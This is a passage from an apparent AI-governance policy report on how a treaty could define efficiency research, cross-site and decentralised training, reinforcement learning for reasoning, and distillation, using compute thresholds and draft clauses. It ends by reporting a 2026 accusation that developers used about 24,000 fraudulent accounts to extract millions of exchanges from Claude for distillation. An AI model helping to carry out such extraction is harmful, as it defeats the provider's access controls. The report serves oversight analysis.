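Barnett estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 pretraining innovations. He took them from Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the three earlier models on which these were based, so a leading developer had adopted each one. For each innovation, he added up the estimated compute for every model trained in the paper that introduced it, including versions with parts removed for comparison. He also worked out the capacity of the hardware where the paper gave enough detail. Researchers supplied some of the figures directly.

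Nine of the 36 innovations Barnett studied needed a negligible number of operations. Some of these are more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors didn't have to train a whole model to check that it still worked, but they did need enough chips to test the method at a realistic size. One example is ZeRO, which saves memory by dividing a model's parameters and related data among many chips. Barnett estimates that it required negligible operations but hardware equivalent to about fifty H100s.

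He then estimated that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations under a strict limit equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The limit of eight H100s mentioned earlier would also have allowed about half. These figures probably exaggerate what a limit would prevent, since researchers short of compute could run smaller experiments or use their chips for longer.

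The compute requirements are rising, however. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, total operations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4) and hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold. Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth. If these trends continued until 2028, the median innovation would require 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and around 1,000 H100s. A threshold that misses half of the innovations in Barnett's list might then catch many more of the new ones, although Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could find clusters of 1,000 chips.

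Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers about methods that succeeded. Failed attempts and later tests on larger models would add to the total, perhaps by a lot. He also left out post-training and could not see unpublished methods developed by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The estimates are therefore a lower bound on the compute researchers used, though a more careful team might have reached the same result with less than the estimated amount.

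### Gains that grow with compute

A list of innovations gives minor and major ones the same weight. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much each innovation contributed and whether the combined gains came close to that estimate.

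One study used ablations, or tests that remove or replace one component at a time, to measure how much each modern component improved the efficiency of a Transformer, the design behind most current language models. The model had only 3.6 million parameters. Most components improved efficiency by a factor of less than 2. A newer activation function (a simple calculation inside each layer) gave 1.17, a better way of marking each token's position gave 1.44, and AdamW gave 1.67 over a simpler optimizer. The study also compared a modern Transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. At this small scale, the Transformer was more efficient by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7. The components of a modern model apparently suit one another, so replacing one does more damage than its historical contribution would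 suggest.

This left most of the 22,000 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to each. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 at a loss that small models can reach to 29 at a lower one, and the curves put it at about 77 for the compute that developers typically used in 2017. They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for 2023:

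| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 |
| From Kaplan's to Hoffmann's division of compute between model size and data | 3.7 |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two changes depend on scale and together make up 88% of the total. This share is calculated from the logarithms of the gains, so a hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one.

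The total gain is very uncertain. It ranged from 485 to 35,860 when Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the slopes of the two curves by a quarter in either direction, while holding the loss at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP fixed. Few people have tried to tune large LSTMs, so the real gap might be smaller than the one Gundlach and colleagues measured. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every variation they tried, which is the part of the result that matters for a treaty.

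In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible estimate by a different method. Using results from the paper that introduced the Transformer, they estimated its gain over earlier translation models at 20 to 50. For English to German, the best earlier model had taken 7.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and a Transformer did better with 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>. They also trained small models and found that some methods do harm at small scale. Multi-query attention, which reduces how much data a model stores while generating text, had a gain of 0.67 in a model of about 50 million parameters and 0.93 in one of 110 million.

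Barnett's results suggest that inspectors should pay attention to small experiments, while Gundlach's suggest that the largest gains appear only in big ones. Both can be right, because the compute needed to discover a method has little to do with how large its gains eventually are. By Barnett's estimate, all the experiments in the original Transformer paper took 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, which a single H100 running at half its peak speed could repeat in less than a day. Hoffmann's study, the source of the other scale-dependent change, used over 2,500 times as much compute.

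A register that covered only large experiments in 2017 would have missed the Transformer. A register of small experiments would have listed it among a great many others, and nobody reading it could have known which one to ask about.

### Three inventions under three definitions

A treaty could define efficiency research by its topic, the gain it achieves or the scale of its experiments. FlashAttention, AdamW and the original Transformer are good test cases because developers adopted all three widely, but they otherwise have little in common.

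FlashAttention speeds up attention, the part of a Transformer that compares tokens with one another. The comparison produces a large table of scores, which chips can calculate much faster than they can move in and out of their main memory. FlashAttention reduces this movement by working through the table in chunks. The output is mathematically the same, and the calculation runs two to four times as fast. AdamW slightly changes how an earlier optimizer, Adam, keeps parameters from growing too large. The Transformer began as a system for translating English into German and French.

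| Invention | Topic: ways to improve model design or training | Gain of at least 2 | Tests above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Covered, if the topic includes faster implementations | Not covered: gain of 1 | Not covered: 6.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| AdamW | Covered | Not covered if compared with Adam | Not covered: 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Transformer | Covered, if the topic includes translation | Covered once the results were known | Not covered: 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

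A treaty could define this research by topic. Barnett sorts innovations into changes to a model's architecture, its data, the training process, the resources each step uses, the way training spreads across many chips, and the planning of model size. Drafters could copy this list, and an engineer could apply it without asking about anyone's motives. They would need to word it carefully, because "methods that reduce the number of training operations" leaves out FlashAttention, and "language models that generate text on request" would have left out a translation system. But a list wide enough to cover these inventions also covers a large part of machine learning, including a thesis that compares Adam with AdamW.

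Requiring a minimum measured gain in efficiency would remove nearly all the trivial entries, but it would also remove FlashAttention. Sanderson and colleagues point out that FlashAttention's gain is formally 1, meaning no improvement, because the measure counts operations and FlashAttention saves time without reducing their number. In their tests, it cut the training time of a 110-million-parameter model from 484 minutes to 320. The drafters could measure time instead, but the result would then depend on which chip the laboratory used.

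The measured gain also depends heavily on the reference used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues found a negligible difference between AdamW and Adam. They also show that one series of models can appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers. A company that preferred not to declare could easily choose a reference that made its gain look small. Honest teams would also disagree. For rotary embeddings, the method of marking token positions mentioned above, Sanderson and colleagues measured a gain of 1.87 in their smaller model and 1.35 in the larger, while Gundlach and colleagues measured 1.44. A threshold of 1.5 would have made the same method declarable in one experiment and exempt in the other two.

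A minimum gain also shares a weakness with the American gain-of-function rules, since a team can't know the result in advance.

*Scale of validation.* A treaty could instead require declaration only once somebody tests a method with a large amount of compute. This is easy to measure and would exempt nearly all university work. None of the three papers would have come near 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The definition would cover a method later, when a frontier developer tested it before using it in an expensive run. It would also need a second limit on the number of chips used at once, because research like ZeRO takes few operations but a lot of hardware.

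### Declaring methods when developers adopt them

No single definition covers the three inventions without either covering most of the field or depending on a disputed number. The most practical solution is probably to combine topic with scale and to accept that the treaty will learn of a method when a large developer takes it up:

> (1) A developer that declares a training run shall list each change in model design, data preparation, training method or implementation that it has introduced since its last declared run and for which it measured a saving in training compute, time or memory. For published methods developed by others, a citation is enough. (2) An organisation that must declare its annual compute shall also describe any such change that it tested with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in total, or on more than 1,000 H100-equivalents at once, even if it does not adopt the change.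 (3) Each description shall state what the developer compared the new method with, and the saving at the smallest and largest scales it tested.

The third clause requires the measured gain to be reported, but the gain does not determine whether a method must be declared. Inspectors would see at once whether a method's gain grows with scale, which in Gundlach's account distinguished the Transformer from nearly every other method. An entry reporting a gain of 1.2 on small models and 5 on large ones would warrant an inspection.

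The paperwork looks manageable. Barnett, an outsider working from published papers, found 36 innovations across five models. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 he catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, so most of the company's entries would have been citations of other developers' work. Developers would object more to declaring their own innovations, because those entries would describe the methods they most wanted to keep from competitors. As with scaling studies, the laboratory could keep the details on its premises for inspectors to read.

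The definition would not cover discoveries at an early stage. It would not have required anyone to declare the research behind FlashAttention, AdamW or the Transformer, and it would not require a start-up with eight chips to declare an advance as important as the Transformer. A state that wanted earlier notice would have to read research papers and hire people to judge which ones mattered.

### Training one model at distant sites

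Narrower areas of efficiency research may be easier to define. One candidate is research on training a single model across sites with slow connections, because the amount of data sent over those connections is a measurable physical quantity.

In ordinary data-parallel training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different data. After every step, the groups exchange and average their proposed adjustments, then apply the result to every copy. For a model with 10 billion parameters at 16 bits each, one set of adjustments is 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. A step in a data centre usually takes far less time than that, so developers put the chips in one building and connect them with very fast equipment.

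DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), a method from 2023, has the sites communicate much less often. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe the procedure:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for H steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its final parameters from its starting parameters and sends the difference.
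4. A second optimizer uses the average of these differences to update the shared model, and the cycle begins again.

With H set to 100, the sites communicate a hundredth as often. The second optimizer has momentum, meaning it carries over part of the direction of earlier updates. This works much better than simply averaging the copies.

Later versions remove other delays. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) sends one fragment of the model at a time while training continues, and shortens each value to 4 bits. Decoupled DiLoCo lets sites continue without waiting for the slowest. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and lets a failed site catch up afterwards. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies of the model differ slightly, so long as they don't drift far apart.

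### How far it has come

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two uses of these methods. In what they call distributed training, one organisation coordinates several of its own sites, usually because no single place can supply enough electricity. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 this way, although neither has said how far apart the data centres were. In decentralised training, many owners contribute hardware and no central body coordinates the work, at least in principle.

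*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as it would have been with conventional methods over the same links. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. The models performed about equally well, with average benchmark scores of 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for ordinary training. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found similarly small differences for models of up to 9 billion parameters.

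Public projects have trained models over the internet:

| Model | Parameters | Training FLOP (approximate) | Hardware | Cost of slow connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups | 8.3 minutes of communication for every 38 minutes of training |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | About 17 groups at a time, each with at least eight B200 chips | 70 seconds for every 20 minutes |
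| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards | 63% as efficient as training on H100s in one place |

The FLOP figures come from the usual formula for pretraining compute. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained the largest of the three and compared it with Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 model from 2023. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on a broad exam-style benchmark and Llama 2 scored 65.6%, though Llama 2 did better on several other tests and was trained on nearly twice as much text. Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. Decentralised projects are far behind the frontier, but they are well past the 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would require a report.

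Unlike the other two, Pluralis-8B was trained without any contributor holding the whole model. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided it into seven consecutive stages, and each contributor held only one. The machines compressed intermediate results about a hundredfold before passing them to the next stage. Over 40 days, machines joined the run 669 times and left it 607 times. Training continued throughout, and the finished model was nearly as good as one trained in the ordinary way.

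### Is communication volume a usable boundary?

This research is hard to define by communication volume, even though a network operator can count the bits that leave a building and the count doesn't depend on anyone's purpose. The research aims to reduce that volume, so a definition that set a minimum would exempt the most successful methods. One that set a maximum would cover every model trained in a single building, because that training sends no updates to other sites.

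Drafters could instead use the ratio of the data that sites send to the data they would have sent by exchanging every value, at 16 bits, after every step. Ordinary data-parallel training has a ratio of 1. INTELLECT-1 sent 8-bit values once every 100 steps, which gives 1/200. Covenant-72B sent one value in 64, at 14 bits for the value and its position, once every 30 steps, which gives about 1/2,200. A limit of 1/50 would cover both and exclude ordinary training.

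This definition is fairly clean for DiLoCo and its close relatives, but it has two weaknesses. One is that the ratio depends on choices that researchers are still changing. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated DiLoCo over a long fibre-optic cable and found that a small network of 22,000 parameters needed only 5 bits per value, which let the link carry three times as many values as it could at 16 bits. A language model early in its training tolerated a single bit. These results may not hold for a large model late in its training, but they suggest that nobody yet knows the minimum volume for a given model.

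The ratio's other weakness is that it doesn't fit Pluralis-8B. Much of that system's traffic consists of intermediate results, whose volume depends on how much text the model processes, so "every value after every step" is the wrong baseline for it. Drafters would need a different baseline for each way of dividing a model among sites, and would have to write new ones as researchers invented new divisions.

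An outsider could not calculate the ratio, because a network operator sees how much data passes but not the size of the model or the length of a step. Inspectors would need the developer to declare those figures, and could then check whether they were consistent with the traffic.

### Where it overlaps with ordinary distributed computing

DiLoCo descends from federated learning, in which phones or other devices train a shared model without handing over their users' data. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that if every device takes one step between exchanges and uses the same amount of data, the standard federated method becomes ordinary data-parallel training. The methods therefore lie on a single scale, from one step between exchanges to hundreds, and drafters would have to choose where to draw any boundary.

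The purposes overlap too. Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo largely to cope with chip failures, which disrupt training within a single data centre as well as across several. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, Decoupled DiLoCo did useful work 88% of the time despite failures, compared with 58% for ordinary training, even when ordinary training could continue on the remaining chips. Improving this figure is routine reliability work, and the same code lets a company train a model in data centres spread across a continent.

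*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a more general objection from Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that a government would need total control over distributed computing infrastructure to govern it as a general capability, which he considers unrealistic at best. This is a strong argument against restricting the technique, but a weaker one against a duty to declare particular training runs, because whoever organises a run knows that it will train a model and roughly how much compute it will use. The objection applies more strongly to finding undeclared runs, since inspectors have no large building to look for when the machines are scattered among many owners.

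### A definition based on location

Location and compute together make a simpler boundary than communication:

> A state shall declare any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in which machines at two or more sites train a single model. A site is a building or a group of adjacent buildings. The declaration shall identify the sites or, if contributors are anonymous, the organisation that admits them. It shall also state how often the sites exchange data and how much.

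The definition would cover INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, which use different methods and all fall below the proposed threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for large runs. Like the nuclear definition of enrichment, it would also cover methods that nobody has thought of yet. A lower threshold makes sense for runs of this kind because inspectors can't rely on finding a large data centre.

The definition would cover little ordinary computing. Reddy's simulations and most federated learning on phones are far too small, and scientific projects that pool volunteers' computers would be exempt unless they trained a model. Frontier developers that train across several data centres would have to declare those runs, but they already have to declare most of them. The definition would miss small-scale research on new low-communication methods. To cover that too, negotiators could require organisations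 above the annual compute threshold to describe any method they test in which groups of machines take more than one training step between exchanges. Google would then have had to declare Decoupled DiLoCo before publishing it, but a university group developing the same method would not.

It is less clear who would file a declaration for a decentralised project, though at present there is usually an identifiable organiser. Pluralis Research runs the program that admits machines to its training runs, and Covenant AI's staff published their model and chose its training settings. But Kryś and colleagues note that some developers want networks with no central point of control, although none had achieved this by mid-2025. If one does, a treaty could place the duty to declare on whoever publishes the software and starts the run. A state could reasonably be expected to find that person only if they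 lived in its territory and used their own name.

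## Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Reinforcement learning for reasoning is a form of post-training in which a model attempts problems and the developer updates it according to a score for each answer. Unlike efficiency research, projects of this kind share a procedure that an engineer can recognise, so the activity is fairly easy to define. Measuring it is much harder because much of the work consists of the model answering questions, which it also does for customers.

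### The training loop

DeepSeek published one of the clearest accounts of the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model, and trained a version called R1-Zero in a loop:

1. Choose 32 problems, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic, whose answers a program can check.
2. Have the model write 16 answers to each problem, including its reasoning.
3. Score each answer. For mathematics, a program compares the result with the known solution, and for programming it runs the model's code on a set of tests.
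4. Adjust the parameters so that the better answers become more probable and the worse ones less probable.
5. Repeat with new problems and the updated model.

DeepSeek repeated this loop 10,400 times to train R1-Zero. It gave the model no human reasoning to imitate, and the scores did not depend on how the model reached its answer.

In step 4, DeepSeek compares each answer with the others to the same problem:

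advantage = (score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58, so the update makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. On an easier problem with three correct answers out of four, each correct answer would have an advantage of only 0.58, so a rare success on a hard problem gets three times the weight. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

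### A large gain from a small stage

R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek then produced the R1 model, released in January 2025, using the same methods and some additional steps to make the reasoning easier to read.

The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 was cheap. DeepSeek reports using 101,000 Nvidia H800 chip-hours for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for preparing training examples, which comes to $294,000 at $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million hours on the same kind of chip for the base model, so the new work added about 5%. The $294,000 leaves out preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older chips.

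Other developers have since spent far more on this stage. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that compute for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. In June 2025 the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis still considered this spending small compared with spending on pretraining. By January 2026 two of its writers, Kourabi and Patel (2026), attributed the main recent gains in capability to increases in reinforcement learning compute. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that the data supplier Scale AI, whose customers include Google DeepMind and Meta, now works mostly on reinforcement learning.

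None of these sources gives the share of a frontier model's training compute that now goes to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI calls the data on how reinforcement learning scales thin, and thinks developers have probably made it much more efficient since o1 and o3. Small experiments give some idea of the best share. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained language models on chess moves and found that the best share rose with the total compute budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. But in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical study, the best share rises and then falls, and pretraining always gets the most compute. Drafters should not assume that reinforcement learning's share will stay small, or that it will eventually replace pretraining.

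### What the scaling studies can predict

Khatri's team, most of whom did the work at Meta, wanted to predict the results of a long reinforcement-learning run from its early part. They used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, mainly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They kept back 1,000 problems and regularly measured how often the model solved them. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

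success rate = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub> / C)<sup>B</sup>)

C is the compute used so far and R<sub>0</sub> is the success rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the success rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A hypothetical run might start at 25%, with a ceiling of 65%, a midpoint of 10,000 chip-hours and B equal to 2. The model would reach 33% after 5,000 chip-hours, 45% after 10,000 and 61% after 30,000. Another 70,000 chip-hours would add less than four percentage points.

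Khatri and colleagues tested each part of the method in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 hours and combined the best choices. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 hours. A curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half and leveled off at a success rate of 64.5%. The power-law curve that researchers use for pretraining would have predicted an eventual success rate of 100%.

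Some of the reinforcement learning methods tested did better than others at first but levelled off at a lower performance. A laboratory that can estimate that limit early can drop such a method before paying for a long run. For a research treaty, the comparison of methods is therefore at least as relevant as the final model.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) is less encouraging about prediction. The team trained two open models, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. The team also fitted the S-shaped curve and a simpler one with no ceiling to the first 200 training steps of the Qwen model. Both fitted well, but when training continued to 350 steps, their predictions held up in mathematics and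 were less reliable for coding and planning. The curve with no ceiling did better for a model trained only on mathematics, and the S-shaped one did better when the training included programming.

Cheng and colleagues also examined whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. In the most common pattern, a trained model solved more problems on the first try but fewer when it had 1,024 tries, which suggests that training had narrowed its range of approaches. On a puzzle called BoxNet, however, the Qwen model improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one try and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. About 13% of its answers after training used a strategy that did not appear in 16 answers from the original model to the same question, though the original might have used it in a larger sample. If a treaty covered only training that "creates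 new capabilities", its parties could therefore disagree about whether it covered an ordinary training run.

### Counting the compute that generates answers

The size of a run can look very different when measured in operations than in chip-hours. Producing one token of an answer takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes the usual six. DeepSeek's method also has an earlier copy of the model process each answer, to discourage the model being trained from drifting too far from it. This takes another two operations per parameter, according to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025).

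R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers, and its base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token. Even if every answer had been as long as DeepSeek allowed, the run would have taken about 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or 2.4% of the FLOP used in pretraining. Khatri and colleagues give a share of 3.75%, but they compared chip-hours.

An inspector who used the hardware method would get a higher estimate. Denain and Wu assume that chips run at 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining. At 35%, R1-Zero's 101,000 hours come to about 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits further training of existing models to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, so the run would be illegal by this estimate but legal by the other. The hardware estimate is too high because chips do fewer operations per hour when generating answers than in pretraining. A model writes one token at a time,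 and its chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory. Khatri's team used 80 chips, 64 of which only generated answers. By the rule of thumb above, those 64 chips did about a quarter of the operations, since the team's method did not use an earlier copy of the model.

The existing rules do not make clear which of these operations count. Under the European Commission's reasoning on unpublished synthetic data, answers generated for reinforcement learning would count towards its higher threshold but not its lower one. California's law and the main treaty draft have no equivalent rule.

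If a treaty counted only the compute used for updates, two runs with the same total compute could fall on opposite sides of a threshold. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) divided the compute for small Qwen models among generating answers, scoring them and updating the model. When a simple program did the scoring, the training scores of a 3-billion-parameter model were often best with about 72% of the operations spent on updates. When another model did the scoring, the best share was about 44%, partly because scoring used so much compute.

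A company could also generate the answers on the servers it uses for customers, and a device monitoring the chips would record much the same activity for training as for customer use. Some of the answers might even be responses to real customer requests. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers, note that companies such as the maker of the coding tool Cursor can use customer data to build training tasks. The clearest rule would be to count every answer that a developer scores for use in training, whoever asked the question and whether or not the developer keeps the answer.

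For this kind of training, chip-hours are probably a better unit than operations. They reflect the hardware time spent generating answers, and inspectors can compare them with a data centre's records. The main drawback is that a wasteful team would reach a threshold sooner than an efficient one.

### A definition in four parts

A definition based on the loop might read:

> A state shall declare any training in which:
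> 1. a general-purpose language model, or a model built from one, produces answers or actions;
> 2. software or another model scores them;
> 3. the developer uses the scores to change the model's parameters, either directly or by selecting which answers to train on; and
> 4. the work takes more than 20,000 H100-equivalent hours, including those spent generating and scoring answers that the developer discards. Runs whose results the developer compares count together.

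At $2 an hour, the threshold corresponds to $40,000 of computing. R1-Zero used five times that much, and the study by Khatri's team used about a million H100-equivalent hours. The third part of the definition covers developers who collect a model's best answers and train on them with ordinary supervised learning, as DeepSeek did at one stage of making R1. Without this part, a laboratory could avoid the definition by describing its work as fine-tuning.

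The definition does not mention post-training, because reinforcement learning may not remain a separate stage. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares the usual sequence of stages with a unified method that mixes data from the earlier stage into the reinforcement-learning updates. The unified method did better at the smaller and larger budgets tested. A laboratory that adopted it could truthfully say it had no reinforcement-learning stage but would still have to declare the training.

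Six cases show what the definition would cover:

| Case | Meets parts 1 to 3? | Declarable? |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover built from a general language model | Yes | If above 20,000 hours |
| Chess model pretrained only on chess games | No, it was never general-purpose | No |
| Robot controller trained from scratch in a simulator | No, it contains no language model | No |
| Robot planner built from a general language model | Yes | If above 20,000 hours |
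| Safety training with a model that predicts human ratings | Yes | If above 20,000 hours |
| Student project on a small open model | Yes | No, it is too small |

A theorem prover suits this kind of training very well because a proof checker can score each attempt with near certainty. Even if the finished system only does mathematics, it started as a general model, and experiments by Cheng's team show that training on mathematics can improve or worsen such a model's performance elsewhere. Only testing would show which, so the definition depends on what the developer started from. Shen's team trained chess models in a similar loop, but those models had never learned anything except chess.

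Robotics used to be easy to exclude because engineers trained most controllers without a language model. Wilhelm and Kao point out that robots increasingly use language models for planning and feedback, and that some models turn images and instructions directly into movements. A factory robot's planner could therefore be declarable. This makes the definition a little too broad, though few robotics groups are likely to use 20,000 H100-equivalent hours on one planner.

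Drafters might want to exempt safety training, but it's simpler to cover it, as the IAEA does with nuclear safety research. In safety training, people rate answers and the developer trains the model to produce ones they would prefer. People can't rate millions of answers, so developers usually train a second model to predict the ratings. Under the definition, that second model is an automatic scorer, just as a proof checker is. Safety training was even harder to separate in DeepSeek's R1, because the final part of its reinforcement learning combined scores for correct reasoning with scores for helpfulness and safety in a single run. An exemption would require DeepSeek to say what fraction of each update was for safety, and there is no obvious way to calculate one.

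Only the compute threshold would exempt the student project, because it uses the same procedure as a frontier laboratory. For *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), researchers trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on one or two machines, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips. They would have to run both machines for more than five months to reach 20,000 H100-equivalent hours. Like other compute thresholds, this one would have to fall as methods improved, which would make it harder for drafters to exempt university projects.

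### Declaring the problems instead of the method

A treaty could define the problems a model practises on, rather than the algorithm. Barber and Denain describe two components, tasks and environments. A task consists of an instruction and a way to score the result. An environment is the setting in which the model works, such as a copy of a travel website, a spreadsheet program or a software project with a bug. One environment may support hundreds of tasks, though many mathematics problems need no environment.

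Inspectors can learn more from the training tasks than from the algorithm. Khatri's team built its best recipe entirely from existing methods, and a developer might use the same recipe to teach a model to book flights or to carry out AI research. A list of tasks would distinguish the two uses. Outsiders might also find evidence of the tasks, because laboratories buy many of them from specialist companies. Barber and Denain report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task and contracts often worth six or seven figures a quarter. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments in a year.

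Tasks and environments would still make a poor starting point for a duty to declare. Developers also use them to test finished models and to produce examples for ordinary fine-tuning, and suppliers often don't know which use a customer has in mind. Many are also public. Hugging Face's *Environments* catalogue, which anyone can browse, includes coding notebooks, chat settings and old Atari games. Almost any software project with automatic tests could serve as an environment, so a treaty that covered every environment would require declarations from much of the software industry.

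It would be more practical to make the tasks part of the declaration for a run that meets the four-part definition:

> The declaration shall state what kinds of task the model attempted, roughly how many tasks there were, how the developer scored them and which outside companies supplied them.

Laboratories would resist even this, since some build tasks in-house partly to keep their training priorities confidential. As with scaling studies, the details could stay at the laboratory, and the declaration could use broad categories such as "repairing software" or "designing machine-learning experiments". For tasks built in-house, inspectors would have no supplier's invoices to check against the list. But they could ask to see the task files, because the training software has to load every task before the model can attempt it.

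## Distillation from one model to another

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Only the source of the student's training data determines whether distillation has occurred, so drafters can define it without mentioning motives or expected results. American legislators have been writing definitions of distillation since 2025, but most of these definitions concern permission to use the teacher, which is a separate subject.

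### How a student learns from a teacher

In the older form of distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. Suppose a text reads "Tomorrow we expect", and the teacher gives "rain" a probability of 70%, "snow" 20% and "fog" 10%. The developer adjusts the student to reduce this loss:

loss = −Σ p × log q

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and Σ means the sum over all tokens. If the student gives the three words 50%, 30% and 20%, the loss is 0.89. The loss is lowest, at 0.80, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Ordinary pretraining uses only the word that came next, so the student could not learn from a single sentence about rain that snow is more likely than fog.

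In the newer form, the teacher generates text and the student trains on it as if people had written it. The text contains only the words the teacher produced, so the student needs many examples to learn what it could have learned from one list of probabilities. But the student's developer needs only the teacher's answers, which any customer can get. Matching probabilities requires much fuller access, so the teacher is usually the developer's own model or an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, sees no evidence that outsiders have obtained full probabilities from closed American models.

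Sokhansanj also counts it as distillation when a stronger model grades a weaker one's answers during reinforcement learning. A treaty can cover this case under its definition of reinforcement learning, since a grade is so short that it would add little to a token count.

### Why compute thresholds miss it

Distillation needs its own definition because it uses so little compute. At two operations per parameter, a teacher that uses 100 billion parameters for each token can generate 10 billion tokens with about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. If the student is an open model with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, its pretraining took 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and training it on the teacher's text adds only 4.8 × 10<sup>20</sup>. The total for all three steps is still below the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at which the proposed definition of large runs would require a declaration. That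 definition counts the compute used to generate the data, but not the far larger amount used to train the teacher.

### The disputes of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models:

| Developer | Exchanges | What the requests concentrated on |
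|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and rewording replies on politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

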